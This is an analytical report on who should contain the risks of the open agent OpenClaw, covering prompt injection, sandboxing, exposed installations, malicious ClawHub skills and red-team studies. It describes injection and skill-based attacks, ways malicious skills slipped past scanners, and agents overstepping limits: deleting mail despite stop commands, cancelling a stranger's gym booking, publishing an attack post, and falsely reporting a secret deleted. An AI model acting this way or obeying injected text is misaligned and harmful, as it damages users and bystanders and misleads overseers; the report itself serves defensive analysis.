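# Who should contain the risks of open autonomous AI agents: large technology companies, cybersecurity firms or users

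## How open autonomous agents work and who has a hand in them

An AI agent is a program that carries out actions chosen by a language model, such as opening files, running commands, sending messages and filling in web forms. An open autonomous agent has public source code, and users install it, connect it to a language model of their choice and let it act on their accounts and files. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, people use it through the chat apps they already have to send email, summarise their inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights.

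An agent needs access to an inbox to clear it, and anyone who can steer the agent has that access too. Several parties each supply part of the system, including the user, the agent's developers and the company whose language model it calls, but none of them controls all of it. When an agent leaks a password or deletes the wrong email, it is hard to tell who could have prevented it and even harder to decide who should have.

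### A short history of OpenClaw

Steinberger's first version, Warelay, was a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January. He changed the name to OpenClaw three days later, explaining on OpenClaw's site that Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue".

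On GitHub, the site that hosts most open software, users can star projects they like. OpenClaw had 247,000 stars by 2 March 2026 and over 360,000 by May, and Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, called it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Starring a project takes one click, so these figures measure attention better than use. Developers had also made 47,700 copies of the code for themselves by early March, which is a somewhat firmer sign of use.

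In February Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August. By OpenClaw's own count, 933 people contributed to it, 569 of them for the first time, through more than 16,000 proposed changes to the code. A much smaller group, the maintainers, decides which of these changes go in.

### What "open" means

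The MIT licence, one of the most permissive, lets anyone read, change and share OpenClaw's code. The agent runs wherever the user installs it, such as on a laptop, an old desktop or a rented server. It works with many language models. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a research survey by Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude, Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Qianwen among the choices. Users can instead run a model on their own hardware.

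Strangers can also extend the agent by writing skills, which users download from a public marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is an add-on containing written instructions, and sometimes code, for doing a task. Wang and colleagues divide a typical skill into a description that helps the agent decide when to use it, the instructions, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. Because the instructions are ordinary prose, a skill can change what an agent does without containing any code.

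A hosted agent differs on most of these points. One company runs it on its own servers, picks the model, decides which tools it may use and keeps the logs. The company can also switch the agent off for every customer at once. Nobody can do that with OpenClaw. A maintainer who finds a flaw can publish a fix, but each user has to install it, and a developer who runs an altered copy may never install it.

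When he announced the new name, Steinberger promised "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." and then "Your data". The promise about the machine is accurate, but the one about data needs qualifying, because the maintainers state in OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* that not all data stays local.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user sends the agent a WhatsApp message: "clear my inbox and book the dentist".

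Users take on some risk before they send the agent a first message. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* requires WhatsApp on a phone, a machine that stays on, and an API key, a password that lets a program use a company's language model, for which the company charges the user's account. OpenClaw keeps such credentials in one folder of the user's home directory. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the WhatsApp login is in its own file, and the model keys and access tokens are in databases. The maintainers recommend file permissions that shut out every other account on the computer, but these do little to restrict the agent itself, which on an ordinary installation runs under the user's own account. OpenClaw's documentation on secrets warns that an agent can read any unencrypted password stored where it has access.

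The message passes through the chat company's servers, which keep a record, and reaches the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that runs continuously and connects chat apps, the language model and tools. The gateway first checks who sent the message. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels by default send an unknown sender a pairing code and ignore the message. This check is important because everyone who can message an agent with tools can use that agent's powers.

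Next the gateway puts together the text that the model will receive. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists OpenClaw's base instructions, descriptions of the skills, and a set of files from the agent's workspace. One file holds the user's preferences and another holds long-term facts and decisions. By default, these files can total up to 60,000 characters. A seven-word request can therefore reach the model provider along with many pages of standing instructions and notes about the user's life. Someone who runs a model at home avoids sending this text to a model provider, though their chat messages still pass through the chat company.

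The model replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "list the unread messages". OpenClaw checks that the call has the right form and runs it. This check doesn't establish whether the call is a good idea, and on the default settings no person has to approve it. In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the maintainers describe running commands on the user's machine without approval prompts as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw then sends the output, here the senders, subject lines and bodies of emails, back to the model, which picks the next action. The cycle repeats until the inbox is clear.

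By now the model provider has received every email the agent opened. The mail service has seen a valid login and some messages being archived. Everyone who emailed the user this week has had the chance to send text to a model that can run commands.

To book the dentist appointment, the agent needs a browser. By default it uses one that is separate from the user's own. If the booking site requires a login, the user can sign in there once or let the agent control the Chrome browser they use every day. OpenClaw's browser documentation describes an extension for the second option that works when nobody is at the computer. According to OpenClaw's *Browser control risks*, the agent can then act as the user on any account that browser is signed in to. The extension can limit the agent to a chosen group of tabs, but OpenClaw recommends giving it access to all tabs for new connections to a personal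 browser. The dentist's website receives what looks like an ordinary request from a signed-in customer.

The agent then reports back in the chat and OpenClaw saves a transcript, which can include file contents, the output of commands and passwords the user once pasted in. OpenClaw masks the secrets it recognises, but any program with access to the disk can read the rest. The agent may also write itself a note, for example that the user always archives newsletters. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that these notes are plain text files, and that a background process adds the useful ones to long-term memory but leaves out material from untrusted sources. This filter addresses a known attack, described by Wang and colleagues, in which a poisoned note can keep steering an agent long after the email or page it came from has disappeared. This can happen when nobody is chatting with the agent,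 because OpenClaw runs all day and wakes at intervals on what United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* calls a heartbeat cycle.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The email is the weak point in this story because it can contain a prompt injection, which is text in an email, web page or file that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term some years before writing *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which gives the example of a friendly message to someone's assistant. The message claims that the user wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox.

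A model may comply because the user's request, the notes, the skill and the stranger's email all reach it as one long sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equally dependable separation. OpenClaw puts markers around outside text to label it as untrusted, which helps, but the model may still follow instructions in that text.

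OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so the rate for harmful actions of any kind may be higher. Even at a 0.5% success rate, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. *Prompt injection* adds that attackers who adapt to a particular defence have broken state-of-the-art ones more than 80% of the time. It recommends a strong model as the first and cheapest layer of defence, with hard limits behind it.

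Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes the three conditions that let a successful injection turn into theft: the agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can send data out. Almost any way of sending data out is enough. For example, an agent that can load an image from a web address can hide stolen text in the address. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft.

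The inbox request meets all three conditions through mailbox access alone, since a mailbox holds private data, accepts text from anyone and can send messages anywhere. Cutting off the agent's communication with the outside world would remove one condition, but the agent could then not book an appointment. A user could instead give one agent access to the mail but no way to send anything, and another access to the booking site but not the mail. This would be safer, but most people won't go to that much trouble for a dental appointment.

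The trifecta is a test for data theft only. A malicious email can cause an agent to delete the user's files even if the agent has no way to send data out, and an agent can do harm without any attacker if it misreads a legitimate instruction.

### Containment, detection and training

Containment means limiting what an agent can reach or do through controls it cannot change. A note in the agent's memory that reads "never email strangers" does not qualify, because it only adds text to the model's input, which the model may not follow. OpenClaw's maintainers say that memory "does not enforce policy". A setting in the OpenClaw configuration file is stronger, but an agent with unrestricted command access on the same machine may be able to edit the file.

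The usual means of containment is a sandbox, a closed environment in which a program can access only the files, networks and passwords it has been given. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a container for the agent's tools that by default has no network connection and has a working folder separate from the user's. The gateway stays outside the container, and the user can exempt particular tools. The maintainers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". The larger limitation is that it is optional. Unless the user turns it on, the tools run directly on the machine, and the agent's workspace is only the folder where it starts.

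This seems inconsistent with the maintainers' stated order of priorities. They put identity first (who may talk to the agent), scope second (where it may act) and the model last, because they assume someone will manage to manipulate the model. The defaults closely follow the first priority but leave most of the work on the second to the user.

Other companies place the barrier further from the agent. Docker (2026), which sells software for running programs in isolation, describes a product that runs OpenClaw in a small virtual machine with a checkpoint on its network traffic. The checkpoint can block connections to unapproved addresses. It also adds the API key to each request as it leaves, so the agent never holds the key and cannot leak it. But an agent can still send out other data through approved connections, for example by email if it is allowed to use a mail service. Anthropic warns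 in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code that a sandbox with outgoing network access can still leak whatever the agent can read.

The access an agent has inside the sandbox therefore matters as much as how well the sandbox isolates it. Least privilege is the principle of giving a program only the access its task needs. For the inbox, that might be permission to read and archive mail but not to send or permanently delete it. For the dentist, it is a browser with one login. The maintainers suggest also applying the principle to untrusted mail, by having an agent without tools read it and pass a summary to the main agent.

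Model providers train their models to ignore instructions that arrive in emails, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. Detection means watching what an agent does and raising an alarm, or stopping it, when the activity looks wrong. In Willison's password-reset example, training works if the model disregards the email, and detection works if a monitor recognises the forwarding as theft in time. Containment works if the agent has no means of sending mail to the attacker's address, regardless of what the model decides or whether anyone is watching.

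Willison is scornful of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying. This is a sound objection to relying on detection alone, but containment can't prevent every mistake either. An agent with permission to archive mail can archive the wrong mail without leaving the sandbox, and only a better model or an attentive monitor will help with that.

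### Who holds which controls

Each of these protections depends on someone who is able to provide it. Only the model provider can train a closed model. Containment has to come from a layer underneath or around the agent, such as the operating system, the container or the network, and someone has to switch it on.

| Party | What it controls | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Which accounts, files, skills and model the agent gets; whether the sandbox is on | Hidden instructions in mail and web pages; most actions as they happen |
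| Maintainers | The code and default settings of the next release | How a given installation is set up and what it is doing |
| Skill authors | The instructions and code in their skill | Which other tools and data sit beside it, unless the skill sends data back |
| Model provider | The model's training; filters on requests; whether a customer's key works | Files and passwords the agent has not sent; whether a sandbox is in place |
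| Platform vendor (operating system, chips or cloud) | Which files, programs and networks software on its platform may use | Whether a permitted action serves the user or an attacker |
| Websites the agent logs in to | Logins, limits on an account, extra confirmation for risky steps | Who or what is behind a valid session, and on whose instructions |
| Security firm | Alerts and blocks on machines where a customer has installed its product | Every other machine; often the conversation that led to a command |

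The parties that can set firm limits tend to know least about what the user wanted. The model provider is in nearly the opposite position, since it receives the whole conversation but cannot control the machine where the commands run. The user has the widest choice of controls, but makes most of those choices at installation, before anything has gone wrong, and needs some knowledge of containers and file permissions to choose well.

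The table shows roughly who can contain an agent. Who should contain it also depends on who chose to run the agent, who profits from it, who could have foreseen the harm and who could prevent it at the least expense. The party most able to contain an agent may therefore not be the one that should. The maintainers could reach every new installation by changing one default, yet they give the software away under a licence that disclaims liability. A platform vendor could block a great deal, but it did not write the agent or ask anyone to install it, and its customers may not want a computer that overrules them.

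OpenClaw's maintainers use a trust model in which each gateway has a single trusted operator or a team whose members trust one another. They close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, because no change to OpenClaw's code would make the underlying models immune to prompt injection. It also means that the user bears the loss when the sandbox is off and a hostile email gets through.

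Willison came to a similar conclusion five months before OpenClaw existed. He argued that companies can close the leaks in their own products but can do nothing for people who combine tools from different sources, so those people have to avoid the trifecta themselves. The argument is persuasive as it applies to the makers of individual tools and models. But an operating system lies beneath all the tools a user might combine, so its vendor can limit them together without knowing in advance which ones they will be.

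## What went wrong with OpenClaw in 2026 and who could have prevented it

OpenClaw's first widespread problem in 2026 came from users who opened the web page that controls their agent to the whole internet. The page, which is part of OpenClaw's gateway, was designed for use on the computer running OpenClaw, but many users ran OpenClaw on a rented server and wanted to reach their agents from anywhere.

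### Exposed installations

Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for Bitsight, a company that measures organisations' exposure to attack, traces how this happened. During setup, users choose whether the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, from any network or from a private one. Those who chose any network got an error because the control page refused insecure connections from other machines. The error message named the setting that turns this check off. OpenClaw still required a password or token, but it accepted one that was a single letter long. Other users put a relay program in front of the gateway, which made every visitor appear to be connecting from the gateway's own machine and could leave the control page without a login. Versions before the renaming of 30 January also let users turn the login off, and Cruz found people still installing one of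 them after its replacement came out.

Bitsight counted almost 1,000 exposed installations from 1 to 27 January and more than 30,000 from 27 January to 8 February. The counts come from different scans, so the difference can't be read as a thirtyfold rise. The first scan was a general survey that covers the internet slowly. The second searched the whole internet every day for OpenClaw alone, and its total includes installations that had since gone offline. Exposure still grew very quickly, as the daily scan recorded a 177% rise between 27 and 28 January.

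Other firms' counts were of similar size. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports more than 21,000 exposed installations on 31 January. The security firm SecurityScorecard found exposed control pages at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that 12,812 installations had flaws that could let an outsider run commands.

According to Krebs on Security (2026), the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed servers and warned that a visitor to a misconfigured one could read every credential the agent used, along with months of private messages. Attackers were also looking for exposed servers, and a decoy that Cruz describes received its first probes within minutes. Evidence of actual theft is weaker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that SecurityScorecard had linked 549 exposed installations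 to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't establish that the intruders came in through OpenClaw.

The users opened these pages themselves, often after clicking past a warning, and Steinberger had written that "most non-techies should not install this". But the maintainers were better placed to prevent the problem. They could have required a long random token, which would have inconvenienced almost no one, and they did remove the option of having no login. Hosting companies could also have helped by blocking OpenClaw's usual port on new servers until a customer chose to open it. The technology sector accounts for 94.61% of observations in Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint*, largely because Bitsight attributes each server to the company that owns it, not the customer renting it.

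### Flaws in the code

By late April, a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, according to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Most were rated below high severity, but over 100 were rated high, which means they could lead to major damage such as data theft. Over 10 were rated critical, which means a remote attacker could easily take full control without a login.

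The total doesn't measure harm, since researchers look harder at popular software and a listed flaw may never have hurt anyone. But it fits IMDA's account of OpenClaw as a hobby project, written largely by AI and released with little security testing. The total may also leave out many ways to misuse an agent, because the maintainers don't count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability.

The maintainers were best placed to fix these flaws, and they worked quickly, publishing 106 releases in 230 days by OpenClaw's count. But users had some reason to delay updating, because TechSpot found complaints through July that the gateway would not start after an update.

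### Agents that harmed their own users

Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, understood the risks better than most users. In February she asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the older part of a conversation to make room in the model's input. Yue said in posts reproduced by Willison (2026) that her original instruction was lost during compaction.

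The agent began deleting mail. Yue's screenshots show her asking what it was doing and then telling it to stop three times in three minutes, with no effect. She had to run to the computer to stop it. TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* reported that she lost hundreds of emails.

The maintainers controlled both things that failed. OpenClaw kept a safety rule in text that it could later discard, and a stop message from the user's phone didn't interrupt the work. Yue could also have given the agent read-only access to the mailbox. That would have been enough for a task that only involved making suggestions, and the restriction would have held whatever dropped out of the conversation. IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through system controls for this reason. But if the head of a safety team relied on an instruction in a chat, most users will too.

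Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw to send him a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Steinberger responded that the tool is "simply not done yet", according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). That is a fair warning to someone deciding whether to install it, but Boyd's contacts had made no such decision. An hourly message limit in OpenClaw's iMessage connection would have kept the damage small, whatever the cause.

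It is less clear that the agent malfunctioned in the case of Jack Luo, a computer science student. Luo had set his agent up to explore its capabilities and connect to sites built for agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening possible matches without his explicit direction. Luo said the profile didn't reflect him authentically. A narrower instruction would have helped, but MoltMatch was best placed to prevent this because it could have asked people to confirm their profiles before it published them. Such a check might also have protected a Malaysian model whose photos appeared on a MoltMatch profile without her consent.

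### Agents that harmed other people

In August an Australian man named Andrew, who works in the AI industry, asked OpenClaw to book gym classes for him. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found that it could book classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for one class, so he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had removed another customer from the list while testing what it could do, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). Andrew asked it to reverse this, but it said it could not add the person back, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

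Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The hack was simple because the booking software never checked whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it, as The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains. The software's developer could have prevented the cancellation with one routine check, which would also have stopped a human customer from cancelling someone else's reservation.

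That check would not have corrected the agent's behaviour. Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent tried it out on a stranger's booking. Anthropic could train its models to avoid this, and a prompt asking for approval would have let Andrew refuse. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, called the case an example of specification gaming, in which an agent reaches its goal by a route the user did not intend. Its notice (ASD, 2026) advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and review their actions, and advises online services and software developers to find and fix their flaws. It has no advice specifically for model providers or agent makers, although they had as much influence over this outcome as the user did.

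Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib, faced a more personal attack. In February he rejected a code contribution from an account that appeared to be an OpenClaw agent. The account responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice, and later apologized. Willison thought an agent could plausibly have done this unprompted, but pointed out that its operator could just as easily have told it to. The anonymous operator eventually contacted Shambaugh. Whether or not the operator ordered the post, they were best placed to prevent it, by requiring approval before the agent published anything under its own account.

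### Failures in other companies' systems

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta bought in March, launched on 28 January. Within days, it emerged that an unsecured database let anyone take over any agent's account. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found a database key in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. The key gave full access to 1.5 million login tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents.

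About 17,000 people had registered those 1.5 million agents, so the leak affected far fewer people than the number of tokens suggests. But the key allowed changes to the data as well as reading, and agents regularly visited the site to read posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions for agents running on other people's computers. Wiz reported the problem and Moltbook fixed it within hours. The site's founder, Matt Schlicht, who said he "didn't write one line of code" and had an AI assistant build the site, was responsible for preventing it. No setting in OpenClaw could have secured Moltbook's database, although users could have kept their agents off the site.

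Some people had OpenClaw installed on their computers without choosing it. The developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an AI tool to sort bug reports from the public. An attacker hid an instruction in the title of one report, then used several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Krebs on Security reported that the update put an unwanted copy of OpenClaw, with full access to the machine, on thousands of systems. Cline's developers could have prevented this by keeping the tool that read text from strangers separate from the system that publishes their software.

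### Two tests with no real victims

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command access on isolated virtual machines. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

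The agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email containing it. A researcher who adopted the owner's display name couldn't fool an agent in a channel where it had already seen the researcher's account, but the same trick worked in a new private channel. There the agent deleted its own files and handed over administrative control. In another case, an agent tried to protect a stranger's secret by wiping its local email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the online mailbox.

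The agents also withstood some attacks, including instructions hidden in images and encoded text. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The conditions were also harsher than OpenClaw's trust model is designed for, since many people could talk to each agent. But nothing stops several people from controlling the same agent, as Tangermann notes in *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*. The maintainers could address the impersonation failure by having the gateway check an account's permanent ID before it carries out an owner's command, so that the model never has to identify the speaker.

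Varonis, which sells data security software, tested an agent in a more ordinary job, managing a work inbox. For *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the company's researchers filled a mailbox with fake credentials and customer records and sent the agent four kinds of deceptive email. They used two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two sets of instructions. The stricter set told the agent to watch for phishing and verify senders.

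| Deceptive email | Basic instructions | Stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Team lead" urgently needs login details | Sent them to an outside address | Sent them to an outside address |
| "Colleague" wants this week's customer list | Sent records of 247 customers | Sent records of 247 customers |
| Gift card offer with a malicious link | Opened the page and entered made-up details, then refused to continue | Blocked |
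| Fake timesheet app asks for account access | Refused after inspecting the request | Refused after inspecting the request |

The agent handled the technical tricks fairly well but failed when a message looked like normal office work. The extra instructions helped only with the gift card scenario. Varonis says the instructions measurably reduced the rate of compromise but gives no figures, and four scenarios are too few to estimate the reduction. The result is still evidence against relying on written warnings, since the agent had an explicit rule about verifying senders and sent the passwords anyway.

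A firmer control, which Varonis also recommends, would be to require a person's approval before the agent emails anyone for the first time. This would have stopped both serious leaks without the agent having to recognise a lie. The company running the agent could adopt the rule itself, and the maintainers could make it the default for everyone.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

Version 2.0, released on 30 August, dealt with some of these problems. According to TechSpot, OpenClaw now masks requests for credentials so that secrets stay out of the chat history and the model's input. It can limit the agent to files in its workspace, and it shows where a plugin came from before the user installs it. One-time approvals now expire if an automated task changes its behaviour.

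The sandbox is still off by default. Secrets are still stored unencrypted on disk, a weakness that Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* had criticised. None of the changes TechSpot lists would have preserved Yue's instruction or stopped the gym agent from cancelling a stranger's place.

One of the release's main aims was to make OpenClaw easier to set up. The installer detects AI subscriptions and models the user already has, and it leaves most configuration until after the first conversation. Leaving the sandbox off is defensible because it blocks much of what people install an agent to do, but simpler installation brings in people who know less about the risks and are less likely to look for the setting. IMDA argues that users should accept such risks deliberately, not because they overlooked a default, and by that standard 2.0 moved in the wrong direction.

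In an example from OpenClaw's announcement, a user's brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father, and the user tells the agent to find the receipt in their email and send the brother the answer. Varonis's attacker exploited the same sequence of searching private email and sending out the result. The announcement's example is safer only because the user has vouched for the person asking.

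### The failures by cause

| Cause | Cases | Best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe defaults and weak checks | Exposed control pages; unencrypted secrets; tools running outside a sandbox | Maintainers, then hosting companies |
| Errors by the model or agent software | Yue's inbox; probably Boyd's messages; the gym agent's experiment | Maintainers for lost instructions and missing limits; model providers for bad judgement |
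| Other people's infrastructure | Moltbook's database; the gym's cancellation flaw; unconfirmed MoltMatch profiles | Whoever runs the service |
| Deceptive content | Cline's bug report; the Varonis emails; impersonation in *Agents of Chaos*; malicious skills | Whoever decides what the agent may send or run |

Some cases had more than one cause. The gym customer lost a place because an agent used bad judgement and a check was missing, and fixing either problem would have prevented this. The bug report sent to Cline was deceptive, but it did damage only because the company's systems let it through.

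The user comes first only in the last row, and only when an individual running an agent decides what it may send. Users could have avoided many of these failures, but usually only by anticipating a problem that someone else could have removed for everyone.

The incidents with Yue, Boyd, Luo and the gym customer involved no attacker, whereas the exposure counts and both tests mainly concern attacks. Accidents are easier to notice than attacks, so these incidents don't show that accidents are the larger danger. People notice at once when their inbox is disappearing, but someone whose agent has forwarded a password may never find out, or may never trace the theft to the agent.

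## The ClawHub marketplace and the firms that scan it

In early 2026 anyone with a file of instructions and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, and nobody had to review the code, as Li, Shu and colleagues point out in *ASTELD* (2026). By the end of January attackers were using the marketplace to distribute password-stealing software.

### How plain instructions can act like a program

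Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for skills, an agent loads every skill's name and description at startup and loads a skill's full instructions only when a task seems to match it.

A sentence in those instructions can have the same effect as a line of code. If it tells the agent to run a setup command first, the agent is able to and may well do so, with all the access its user has given it. The harm can also come days after installation. grith's *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell* gives the example of a developer who inspects and installs a skill on Monday, and whose agent first runs its script on Thursday during a task that looks unrelated.

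Most of the malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026 used a cruder trick, which the security firm Koi documented in *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026). A typical skill offered to summarise YouTube videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet. Its professional-looking documentation listed the installation of a helper program under "Prerequisites". Windows users downloaded a ZIP file and opened it with a password given in the instructions. The password kept antivirus scanners from looking inside the file.

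Mac users pasted a command into Terminal, the program for typing commands to the computer. Part of the command was encoded, which hid its purpose. The command fetched a script from the attackers' server, and the script downloaded and ran a program that Koi identified as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer copies browser data, the Mac's stored passwords, Telegram chats and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

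The Chinese security firm Antiy argues in *ClawHavoc* that technical users were easy targets because they are used to installing extra components to get AI tools working. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes skills that bypassed the user by instructing the agent to decode and run the command itself.

A few attackers hid their malicious code better. Koi found a skill that searched a betting market as promised, but a command around line 180 of its code also gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Another skill, presented as a weather tool, sent the file containing the agent's keys to an outside address.

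### How many skills were malicious

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov, working with an OpenClaw agent, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and checked every finding himself. On 1 February Koi reported that 341 of the skills (12%) were malicious and that 335 of those appeared to come from a single campaign. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but their share had fallen to 7.7% because the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills. The new finds included fake security scanners.

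Some estimates were much higher. In March, Morph's *OpenClaw Skills* (2026) reported that one in five packages on ClawHub contained malware. That figure likely came from the security firm Bitdefender, which Unit 42 cites for a share of about 17% in the first weeks. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* listed about 5,000 available skills, and 17% of 5,000 is 850, close to Koi's 824. The two firms may therefore have found many of the same malicious skills but divided by different marketplace totals. This is a guess, because Bitdefender did not disclose how many skills it had analysed, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

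Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February, more than Koi counted eleven days later, because Antiy included every malicious package in ClawHub's history, even those the maintainers had already removed. Twelve accounts uploaded all 1,184, and one of them uploaded 677. Most of these packages were no longer among the 3,498 skills left after the clean-up, so dividing 1,184 by 3,498, which gives 34%, does not show what share of the remaining skills were malicious.

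Another widely repeated figure, 36%, includes skills with careless mistakes as well as malicious ones. The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills and found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them, or 36.8%. A flaw could be a password that the author had left in the text by mistake, or an instruction to fetch web pages that might contain a prompt injection. Snyk rated the flaws in 534 skills as critical, and its reviewers confirmed 76 skills, or 1.9%, as malicious. Snyk's headline confusingly described all 1,467 as "malicious payloads" and reported prompt injection in 36% of skills, but its data show prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. Snyk and most of the other firms that published counts sell protection against these problems, so they have some interest in reporting larger numbers.

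A second study by Snyk (2026) found that 283 of the same 3,984 skills, or 7.1%, exposed users' credentials through bad design. These skills worked, and their developers had no apparent ill intent. The similarity to Koi's 7.7% is a coincidence.

An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, identified 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) as likely malicious. Cisco tested only one skill, so its result can't support any estimate for the marketplace.

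| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 (12%) |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious | 824 (7.7%) |
| Bitdefender, early February | Not disclosed | Malicious | About 17% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 (1.9%) |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 49 (1.9%) |

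Snyk's 1.9% is probably much lower than Koi's 12% because the maintainers removed many malicious skills between the two counts, and because Snyk counted only those that a person had confirmed. For someone choosing a skill in mid-February, Koi's 7.7% is the best available estimate of the malicious share because it comes from the largest audit with a stated total.

### What VirusTotal checks

ClawHub first responded by adding a reporting button, and the site automatically hid any skill that three users had reported. This helps only after several people have noticed a problem, and password-stealing software shows few visible signs.

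In February OpenClaw added scanning by VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that the scans would cover every skill on the marketplace. When an author publishes a skill, ClawHub packs the files into one archive and computes its hash, a short code that identifies the archive's contents. It then looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. Changing one character in a skill produces a different hash, so the lookup matches only exact copies.

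If VirusTotal has no analysis of the archive, ClawHub uploads it. VirusTotal's Code Insight feature then uses Google's Gemini model to check the instructions and scripts for signs of danger, such as downloading outside code, reading sensitive data or steering the agent into unsafe behaviour.

ClawHub automatically approves skills that Code Insight rates benign. It leaves suspicious skills available with a warning and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. Originally, the scan ran after publication, so users could see a skill before its result came back.

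When it announced the partnership, OpenClaw said that scanning was "not a silver bullet" and that a clean result doesn't make a skill safe. Malicious instructions written in ordinary prose may not match any known virus. Daily scans can also miss changes to a skill that fetches its instructions from an outside server each time it runs, because its author can change what it does without altering any file on ClawHub. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills fetched and ran outside content in this way.

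### The skills that got through

Unit 42 examined the marketplace from February to May and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Its findings became public in June, when Fadilpašić covered them in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026).

Two of the skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets. They used the same fake prerequisites as the January campaign to install password-stealing software on Macs. ClawHub's checks had passed one and given no verdict on the other, even though more than 300 earlier skills had followed the same pattern.

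A third skill, omnicogg, had a malicious command at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal rated the skill clean. The security firm JFrog had publicly identified omnicogg in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. Acting on JFrog's warning would have been enough to stop it, even without better detection.

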